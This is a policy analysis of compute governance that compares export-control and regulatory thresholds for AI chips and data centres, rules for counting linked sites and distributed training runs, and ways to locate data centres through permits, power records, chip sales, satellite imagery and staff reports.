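According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A site with that many could perform 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, almost exactly the EU AI Act's threshold for models. An operator that wanted far more could apply for certification as a "validated end user". Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculate that certification would have allowed an operator more than six times the TPP otherwise permitted for its entire country, in return for a close review of its compliance programme and its business with embargoed countries. BIS would have learned a good deal about the largest foreign operators from these reviews, but only about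 those that wanted more chips.

None of this happened, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, according to the repealing text, the rule "has never been enforced". The repeal removed the country groups, the exemption for small purchases, the data-centre certification and a control on exporting the parameters of some unpublished models. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide rule that extends its authority to US-controlled chips inside foreign-made products. Without that rule, a company could escape the controls by having its servers assembled abroad.

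### Licensing chips that serve restricted customers

"Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (Federal Register document 2026-23529) repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* gives the rule's aim as preventing companies from circumventing chip controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, partly because data centres there were selling computing to Chinese customers.

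Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre that it knows is providing, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the total over all the chips) to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 embargoed countries. A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Ireland.

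It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP, which at 8-bit precision is 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would perform 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a little under half the EU threshold. They would take more than five years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

This is a small amount of hardware. It would draw about 0.9 megawatts at Colossus 1's ratio of power to speed. Renting 758 H100s for 90 days at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour each would cost about $4.5 million. National Law Review puts the same threshold at 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five racks of the GB200 NVL72. It adds that BIS guidance of May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. If the 10 megawatts referred to IT power, that was enough for about 8,100 H100s, more than ten times as many as this threshold.

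Newer chips complicate the conversion. National Law Review gives the B300 a TPP of 54,000, presumably because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic, so only 223 of them are needed to exceed the threshold. Its 16-bit speed would give it a TPP of 36,000. If its 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, 223 B300s training at 8 bits could perform 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a third less than 758 H100s. Customers that rent B300s will therefore reach the threshold with less usable training capacity than those that rent H100s, unless developers learn to train frontier models at 4 bits.

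The threshold is also a computing speed, apparently with no minimum duration. A restricted customer with 700 H100s would stay below it but could perform 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in three years, five times the EU threshold. A customer with 800 H100s for one week would exceed the speed threshold, even though it could perform less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP in that time.

Only computing provided to restricted companies counts towards the 12 million, whatever the size of the site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s and no such customers is unaffected, while one with 1,000 that rents them all to a Chinese company needs a licence for further supplies. An operator cannot avoid the requirement by dividing capacity between linked data centres, because the rule adds their capacity together. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, according to National Law Review, because chips installed there have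 not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent from one of them without triggering this licence requirement.

An older control may apply even below 12 million TPP. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now says this has always covered chips for a data centre whose main remote user is such an entity, with more than 50 per cent of the centre's computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS is urging companies that read the control more narrowly to report their own violations.

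### What suppliers and operators have to check

The threshold depends on who a data centre's customers are, which the company selling it chips often doesn't know. BIS therefore expects the supplier, before shipping, to obtain information about the operator's checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator refuses or can't answer, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. If it ships without doing so, BIS will presume it knew the chips were going to a restricted use.

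Operators have to check more than their own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when an unrestricted customer uses the data centre to train models for a restricted company, help train them or provide them. A Singaporean developer that serves a model to a Chinese client could therefore fall under the rule, even though the client never rents a chip. The law firm expects operators to need new contracts with their customers, and those customers may need new terms with their own clients.

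If an operator starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies after the chips are installed, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though no hardware has moved. The operator then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original import. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that anyone who supplies such chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this and keep a record of the warning.

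Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS decides each application on its merits, so approval isn't certain. The deadline applies to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing, which the rule doesn't define. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS means the 12 million TPP threshold.

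It is also unclear whether operators have to add separate restricted customers together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same data centre. Each has access to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but their combined 15.8 million is above it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find no clear answer in the rule and advise companies to document the method they use. The safer option for an operator is to add the two together.

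The rule has an exception for recommender systems, which rank products or posts for online shops and social media. The supplier has to tell BIS which restricted company is using the system, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made. The data centre must provide the computing only for that purpose, and the system can't generate new text, images or software. This is hard to check from outside, because the same chips could train a language model instead. Katten also note that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception, as it says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

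The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. Officials in other countries who want to copy the rule would need to check whether their own export law covers services.

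### Why the November 2026 rule is not a register

The rule's monthly reports fall under a provision separate from the 12 million TPP threshold. That provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments to BIS. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

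These reports come closer to a register of capacity than anything else in the rule. BIS could multiply quantity by TPP, add up the shipments to each destination, and estimate how much capacity a US company is building there. But the reports apply to five countries and to new shipments by exporters relying on the exclusion. They say nothing about chips installed earlier, and nothing about whether a site is training a model. (Malaysia has said that it will require its own disclosures from data centres.)

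Elsewhere, BIS finds out about a site mainly when someone applies for a licence, claims the recommender exception or answers its questions. The customer checks may produce a lot of useful information, but chip sellers and data centres will keep it in their own files. An operator with no restricted customers can own far more than 12 million TPP without telling BIS anything. The rule licenses supply to certain customers, and in early December 2026 its threshold is the only US capacity threshold in force.

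### A threshold for halting development

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower threshold, 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, because it has a different goal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI more capable than people until they know how to make it safe. No government has adopted the draft.

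Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers. At 40 per cent utilisation they could perform 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, about a hundredth of the EU threshold. A threshold of 16 chips makes sense alongside the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer with 16 hidden H100s would need about two and a half years to reach that limit, or two years at the 50 per cent utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, and inspectors would have that long to find the chips. With 758 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the same run would take 19 days.

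A hidden cluster just above the limit would not be dangerous on this calculation either. The margin is there because such a treaty has to work against a government or company that tries to cheat, for instance by connecting many small clusters or finding more efficient ways to train. The 2023 order had less need for a margin because it relied on companies to report themselves. The drawback of the treaty's margin is that universities and small businesses with three servers would come under international supervision.

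### Thresholds on models

Laws that regulate models set thresholds in training FLOP, regardless of where the training took place. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains, its developer then has additional duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act is in force, and the European Commission can change the threshold. The Act applies to models offered in the EU even if they were trained elsewhere, so the Commission may know that a model is above 10^25 FLOP without knowing which data centre it was trained in.

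California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Because a model had to meet both conditions, developers could have trained larger models without extra duties as computing became cheaper. In October 2026, a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $96 million at the price of completed rentals, which is below the cost threshold, but about $124 million at the median advertised price. The bill left the developer to make a reasonable assessment of the price, and in a close case that assessment could have decided whether the law applied.

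The bill also set a threshold for sites. Operators of clusters with at least 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 100 gigabits per second would have had to identify customers who used enough computing to train a qualifying model. The bill took its definition of a large cluster from the federal order, which had used it to collect information about the clusters rather than their customers.

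Model thresholds and site thresholds miss different things. A model threshold applies to a run split across several data centres, each too small to report, but it depends on the developer counting honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical means of checking such figures. A site threshold gives officials something to check them against, since a developer that declares no large runs but rents 50,000 H100s for a year has some explaining to do. It also brings in sites that only run models for users. (Critics of both approaches object that computation is an imperfect guide to risk.)

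### Why the thresholds are so far apart

The table gives the number of H100s a developer would need to reach each of the two model thresholds in 90 days. The other rows give the training computation that the listed hardware could deliver in that time.

| Threshold | What it applies to | Status, early December 2026 | H100s | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: 16 H100-equivalents | Clusters outside monitored facilities | Researchers' proposal | 16 | 9.8 × 10^22 |
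| November 2026 rule: 12 million TPP | Computing that foreign data centres provide to restricted companies | In force | 758 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act: 10^25 FLOP | Models | In force | 1,600 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: 26.9 million TPP | One customer's unlicensed purchases in a year | Repealed, never enforced | 1,700 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| SB 1047: 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models | Vetoed | 16,200 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
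| AI Diffusion Rule: 790 million TPP | All capped imports of a middle-group country | Repealed, never enforced | 49,900 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal: 10^20 operations per second | Large clusters reported to the US government | Order revoked; proposal apparently never finalised | 50,500 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The highest site threshold is about 3,200 times the lowest. A threshold depends mostly on what the government intends to do about sites above it and how much harm the government expects from sites just below it. Technical disagreement can't explain the gap, since the choice of number format changes a threshold by only a factor of two and utilisation usually matters less.

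The 2023 order only required companies above the threshold to file a report, and the government was interested in the largest models, so it could start with a high threshold. The November 2026 rule is meant to deny computing to particular companies. BIS evidently thinks that even a model well below the frontier could be worth denying them, and it can set a low threshold without burdening most data centres because most have few or no such customers. The draft treaty is meant to make it impossible to finish a forbidden training run in secret, which requires the lowest threshold of all, applied to everyone.

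These thresholds would work poorly in a general register of data centres. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 could have filled at most about 300 sites at the order's threshold, but 19,800 sites with 758 H100-equivalents each, or more than 900,000 sites with 16 each. Even if the real numbers were far lower, an authority that applied the 12 million TPP threshold to every data centre, regardless of its customers, would still require reports from many sites that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

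The order's threshold, by contrast, is too high, because it leaves out sites that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A register of sites able to train models of that size would need a threshold between 5,600 H100-equivalents, for the longest sensible run, and 48,700, for a 30-day run. None of the site thresholds in the table falls in that range. The 10-megawatt figure in BIS's May 2025 guidance does, at about 8,100 H100-equivalents, but BIS chose it to tell exporters which buyers to examine more closely.

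## Deciding what counts as one data centre

An official can't apply a threshold of 16,200 H100-equivalents per site without first deciding where a site ends. A company may spread its chips over several buildings on one campus or over campuses hundreds of kilometres apart, and a developer may rent from several companies at once. If no single place reaches the threshold, nobody has to report, even if the places together could train a model the government wants to know about. A law with a per-site threshold therefore needs an aggregation rule to determine which chips are counted together. The rule can group chips by building, campus, network, owner or customer.

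### Buildings and campuses

A single building is the simplest unit because it has an address, an electricity supply and an entrance for inspectors. But the result would then depend on how chips are divided among buildings: 20,000 H100s in one building would exceed the threshold, but the same number split evenly between two buildings on the same plot would not. A building can also hold more chips than any one developer could use, because companies that rent out data-centre space often have many tenants in the same building.

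Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, hold AI chips, and have the same hardware owner or facility operator. It sets no hard limit on distance but uses less than 10 km as a rule of thumb. The buildings need not be networked. This definition suits Epoch AI's evidence, since satellite images and permits show where the buildings are but rarely how the cables run.

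Even so, drawing the boundary takes some judgement. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are both in Memphis and both belong to SpaceX's AI subsidiary, but Epoch AI lists them separately, with 276,000 and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. An operator would have to report them to a register whether they were counted separately or together, because each is far above any threshold an official is likely to choose. But two sites with 10,000 each could exceed the threshold only when counted together, so the choice could determine whether their operator had to report.

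Treating each campus as one data centre overstates the capacity available for a single training run when neighbouring buildings have no fast link between them or serve unrelated customers, and understates it when a developer uses campuses in different regions for the same run.

### Networks

Under the US executive order of 2023, machines counted as one large cluster only if they were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and connected at or above a minimum speed. Two halls in one data centre without a fast enough link were therefore two clusters, as were two data centres in different cities, however fast the link between them. The order didn't define "datacenter", so an operator with six buildings on a campus could have argued that they were one data centre or six.

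The November 2026 US rule on remote access drops the condition that the machines be in one place, and adds up the computing that restricted companies receive through "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe these as facilities with physical or digital connections that let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Sharing resources means that a job can use machines at more than one site, and balancing workloads means moving jobs to wherever there is room.

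Suppose three linked data centres each provide 300 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each site has about 4.7 million TPP, below the threshold of 12 million, but the total is 14.2 million, so a supplier that knows of the arrangement needs a licence to send more chips. If the sites were not linked, the rule apparently wouldn't add their TPP together, although the customer would have the same 900 chips.

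The definition therefore matters, but the law firms describe it slightly differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer join the three activities with "and", which suggests that linked sites must do all of them. Katten write "or", so one would be enough. National Law Review mentions sharing "computing resources or workloads" but leaves out replication. WilmerHale emphasise that the sites work "as a unified whole", and Holland & Knight emphasise that they form a single pooled resource.

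The difference matters because cloud companies routinely copy data between distant sites so that a fire or power cut doesn't destroy it. If copying data is enough to link sites, much of a cloud company's worldwide network could count as one data centre. If sites must do all three, two campuses that train a model together but never move customers' jobs between them might not count as linked. The "unified whole" wording fits best with a definition that links sites if they train models together, but not if they only share backup copies.

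The summaries also mention no minimum speed or maximum distance for the link. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer refers to connections that *enable* joint operation, so a link might count even if the operator has never used it that way. The firm expects the definition to be technically hard to apply. Katten advises tracking how much computing each group of related customers receives across all linked sites. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still clarify these points.

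### Owners and customers

An owner rule adds up all the computing capacity a company has, wherever it is. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule did this for some of the operators it certified, which had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The total included chips belonging to the company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile, so a company could not change its share by moving chips to a subsidiary.

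Ownership is easy to look up in company accounts, but a data centre may have several owners, so a rule based on ownership must specify which company counts as the owner. According to Mondaq, BIS split its certification programme in two partly because one company may own the building, another the servers, and a third may have access to the computing. Different companies may also be responsible for physical and digital security.

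Grouping data centres by owner also counts far too much when the owner is a large cloud company, because you can't tell from the company's total what any one customer could train. SpaceX owns about 1.39 million H100-equivalents at the two Colossus sites, but Anthropic has taken all of Colossus 1, so at least a fifth of that total is unavailable to SpaceX's own developers.

Under a customer rule, Colossus 1 would count as Anthropic's, along with any capacity Anthropic rents elsewhere. Epoch AI lists an "Anthropic-Amazon" site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and which has 818,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic uses all of it, the two sites give Anthropic about 1.09 million. Counting by customer comes closer to showing who could train a frontier model, but the total is still too high as an estimate of what one training run could use. Colossus 1 has Nvidia chips, while Amazon equips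 its AI data centres with its own Trainium chips, and it is difficult to train one model on both. Some of the capacity also serves Anthropic's users.

A customer rule is hard to apply because no single provider has the customer's total. Amazon and SpaceX, for example, each know only what Anthropic rents from them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that each provider's records cover only its own services, and that such records leave out companies that use their own machines. It describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. A provider could do this from billing records, without seeing the customer's data or code. In practice, the authority would still have to add the providers' totals together.

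### How one model can train at several sites

The case for counting distant sites together depends on whether a developer can use them for one training run. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. At each step, every site computes a small adjustment to each parameter. The sites exchange these adjustments, average them, and apply the average to every copy. Without this exchange, the copies would drift apart and the developer would end up with several partly trained models.

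If a model with 100 billion parameters is trained across several sites, and the adjustment to each parameter takes two bytes, every site has to send 200 gigabytes per step. This takes 16 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If the computation for a step takes 10 seconds and the chips wait for the exchange to finish, they are idle about 60 per cent of the time.

One solution is a faster link. At 10 terabits per second, the exchange takes 0.16 seconds, less than 2 per cent of the time. Distance also adds an unavoidable delay, but light travels 1,000 km through optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the exchange happens once every 10 seconds. This delay would matter a great deal to chips that divide a single copy of the model between them, because they exchange results many times within each step. Developers therefore keep each copy at one site and send only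 the adjustments over long distances.

The other solution is to exchange less often. DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") is a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains on its own for a few hundred steps. Site k then has its own parameters, θₖ, and sends the others only its overall change, θₖ − θ. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the shared parameters:

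new θ = θ + outer step size × average of (θₖ − θ)

The full method also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which smooths the updates. All the sites then continue training from the new θ. In the example above, an exchange every 500 steps over the same slow link would mean 16 seconds of waiting after 5,000 seconds of work, or about 0.3 per cent.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight groups of chips on small language models of up to 400 million parameters. The models performed as well as ones that synchronised at every step, with 500 times less communication. It wasn't obvious that this would hold for larger models, since copies that train separately for longer might diverge. Charles and colleagues (2025), also at Google, found that the method behaved predictably in models of up to 10 billion parameters. Using more copies made the models slightly worse, but the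 penalty shrank as the models grew. Frontier models are far larger, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

### How large these runs have been

Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in late 2024. Up to 14 servers at a time, on three continents and connected over the ordinary internet, processed a trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Prime Intellect reported that the chips spent 96 per cent of their time computing when all the servers were in the United States and 83 per cent when they were spread around the world. Utilisation was between 36 and 41 per cent, close to the 40 per cent that the capacity calculation assumes for a single site.

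Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. That is about a twentieth of the EU AI Act's threshold and a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Someone may have completed a larger run since, but the gap was so wide that volunteers training over the internet are unlikely to produce frontier models in the near term.

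Frontier developers, however, can afford very fast links between very large sites. Google said in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that it had trained the largest of them across several data centres, synchronising at every step. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 km apart, so that they could work on the same job. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the Atlanta site alone at 769,000 H100-equivalents. None of the three companies appears to have published how much the distance between sites slows training.

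Companies link campuses mainly because it has become hard to find enough electricity, cooling and space in one place. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that engineers now use the term "scale-across" for networks that join buildings, campuses or regions, to distinguish them from networks inside a data centre. Google introduced one called Virgo in 2026 and intends to treat a whole campus as a single system. Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical equipment for these networks. The article also cites researchers at Ohio State University, who warn that chips are getting faster more quickly than the links between them, so communication may take up a growing share of the time.

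Officials keeping a register will know about linked campuses of this size, because each is above the threshold on its own. But if they apply the capacity equation to each campus separately, they may underestimate the largest model the developer could train. The aggregation rule has more effect on medium-sized sites, which may not appear in the register at all.

### Three sites under each rule

In this example, three data centres are each below a threshold of 16,200 H100-equivalents, the capacity needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Site A has 7,000, site B has 6,000 and site C has 8,000. A and B are 5 km apart, and C is 400 km away. The three sites have 21,000 in total, which could finish the run in about 70 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or 77 days if distance reduced the speed by a tenth.

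In the first case, one operator runs sites A and B, another runs site C, and a single developer rents all three. Fast links connect the sites. In the second case, one operator runs all three sites and rents each to a different, unrelated customer, and the sites are connected only by ordinary internet connections.

| What the rule adds together | One developer, two operators, fast links | One operator, three customers, no fast links |
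|---|---|---|
| Each building or site | 7,000, 6,000 and 8,000: no report | 7,000, 6,000 and 8,000: no report |
| Each campus (under 10 km, same operator) | 13,000 and 8,000: no report | 13,000 and 8,000: no report |
| Each fast network | 21,000: report | 7,000, 6,000 and 8,000: no report |
| Each operator | 13,000 and 8,000: no report | 21,000: report |
| Each customer | 21,000: report | 7,000, 6,000 and 8,000: no report |

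The first case is the one a government would want to know about, and only the network and customer rules require a report of it. The operator rule fails in both cases. It misses the developer with 21,000 and requires a report where no customer has more than 8,000. Even with a lower threshold, the 2023 order's definition would also have treated the three sites as separate in both cases, because the machines were not in a single data centre.

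The network rule looks as good as the customer rule here, but only because the links in these two cases are either fast or ordinary. If the operator in the second case installed fast links to balance its customers' jobs, the network rule would require a report about 21,000, although each customer had only its own share. If the developer in the first case used a method like DiLoCo over slower links, a rule with a minimum link speed would no longer count the sites as one. Lowering the minimum speed doesn't solve this, since INTELLECT-1 was trained over the public internet, which connects almost every data centre.

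### Choosing a rule

The campus is the most useful unit for listing places. Officials can find it on a map, compare it with power and planning records, and send an inspector to it. Its main fault is that it sometimes counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre when they don't work together, so an operator has to fill in an unnecessary form. Rules based on a single building would avoid that but miss too many sites to be worthwhile.

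A government that wants to know who could train a frontier model, or to deny computing to particular companies, should add up capacity by customer. The November 2026 rule comes close to this, but it counts only linked sites, so its totals also depend on how the sites are connected. Adding up capacity by owner makes sense for controlling where a company puts its hardware, which was the aim of the AI Diffusion Rule, but is of little use for tracing models. Grouping sites by network links is the best way to estimate what they could do as one machine, and so the largest possible training run, but only the operators can reliably say which sites are linked.

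A register can use more than one of these rules. It could list sites by campus and require each operator to name the other sites it has linked to that campus and the customers that use a large share of it. The authority could then add up capacity by network or by customer. This works only for sites that report, so splitting work across sites below the threshold still weakens the scheme, whichever rule the law applies to larger sites.

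A lower threshold makes up for some of this. If the threshold were 5,600 H100-equivalents (the figure for the longest sensible training run), A, B and C would each have to report even without an aggregation rule.

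## Finding the data centres above the threshold

After choosing a threshold and deciding what counts as one site, an official needs a list of the sites above the threshold. The obvious first step is to ask the operators. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect owners to declare most existing capacity when an agreement begins, so officials would only have to detect the rest. The official can then use permits, electricity records, chip sales, satellite images and reports from staff to check the declarations and look for undeclared sites.

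### Declarations

Operators know how many chips they have, what type they are, and who uses them, whether or not the law requires them to declare it. Some publish this information voluntarily. For example, Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report.

Companies are less reliable about sites they are still building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements by Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, with images of its site in Ajman. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In October 2024 the company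 had promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. An official should treat declared plans as forecasts and check them against images.

### Permits and electricity

Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit gives the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, so an official can estimate a data centre's size before it is built. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Outside researchers depend on what each local government puts online, which varies a lot, but a national authority could ask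 for the documents that aren't online.

A permit shows what a company is allowed to build, which can differ from what it builds. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Aerial photographs from April 2025 show 35 turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and an image from October shows 12.

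Electricity companies know about large sites early, because a data centre has to request a connection. Memphis's utility disclosed in May 2025 that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for another 150. The capacity of a site's connection is a better guide to its size than its electricity bills, since Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average.

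Grid records can also miss a very large site. According to Cleanview, a data company, Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026. It ran on gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, where satellite images showed about 59 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that xAI may have put the turbines across the state border from Memphis to get faster approval. A Tennessee official who checked only the state's own utilities and turbine permits could have missed one of the largest AI data centres in the world.

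Smaller sites are hard to pick out by their electricity use, even when they are on the grid, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw a steady load day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with an estimated 10,275 megawatts between them. A steady load of 10 megawatts is a reason to look at a building, but it doesn't establish that the building contains AI chips.

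### Chip sales

Sales records show who has enough chips for a data centre above the threshold. The public totals are estimates from financial reports and analysts, as The Decoder points out. A government that could require sellers to disclose their records would have more accurate figures. Even the public estimates are useful, because ownership is so concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

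Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest unknown cluster. The limit is loose, since a million chips is nearly twice the roughly 550,000 that Cleanview estimates are in Colossus 2.

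Sales records are little help in locating chips, since a company can buy 100,000 and spread them over several countries. They also leave out chips that reached a buyer unofficially. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarises a Bloomberg report about data centres planned mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, for which Chinese companies intended to obtain chips that US rules bar from China. Nvidia's sales records would not have revealed these sites, but the local authorities had approved their construction. The approvals are evidence of plans but don't show that the chips arrived.

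### Satellite and thermal images

AI data centres resemble warehouses, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. The generators stand in rows along the building and have exhaust stacks instead of fans. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, although in China it is often indoors. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

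Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels ten metres across, which is enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Identifying the equipment requires commercial images with pixels of about 50 centimetres, and counting the fans on each cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A single recent commercial image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars.

Images can also show whether a site is running. Moving fans leave coloured streaks, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. An image from December 2025 shows snow in some of the fan openings at Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei (Epoch AI data, copied in Globaia 2026). Warm air would have melted the snow, so those units were probably off.

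Satellite images are much better for examining a known site than for finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to searching from scratch, since many data halls look too generic. Epoch AI mostly starts from news, company announcements and existing databases. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, saw a large area of cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. It also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

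Thermal images record heat instead of light. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a site started operating. Satellites may soon do the same over larger areas. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched one that can distinguish details of about 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects heat from roofs, cooling units and substations to be visible at that resolution, but recommends further research to test this. Heat would show that a building is using a lot of power, but not what its chips are doing.

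### Reports from staff

People who work on a site can reveal things that no image shows. According to TechNode (2026), people familiar with a data centre that DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia told Bloomberg that it would hold at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. They also said that DeepSeek meant to use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train on them. An official would struggle to learn the number, type or intended use of the chips from any other outside source before the site opened.

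Such accounts are hard to check, and plans change, so they are more useful as reasons to ask questions or send an inspector than as entries in a register. Five of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protection. There seems to be no evidence yet on how often staff would report an undeclared data centre. A small site also has fewer staff who might report it.

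### From cooling fans to H100-equivalents

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates the computing capacity in four steps. It starts by identifying the type of cooling unit and counting the units. It then uses each unit's type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans to predict how much heat the unit can remove. The prediction comes from a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.

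The next step converts cooling into IT power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI's description of the method gives no standard value, but puts total cooling capacity between IT power and total facility power.

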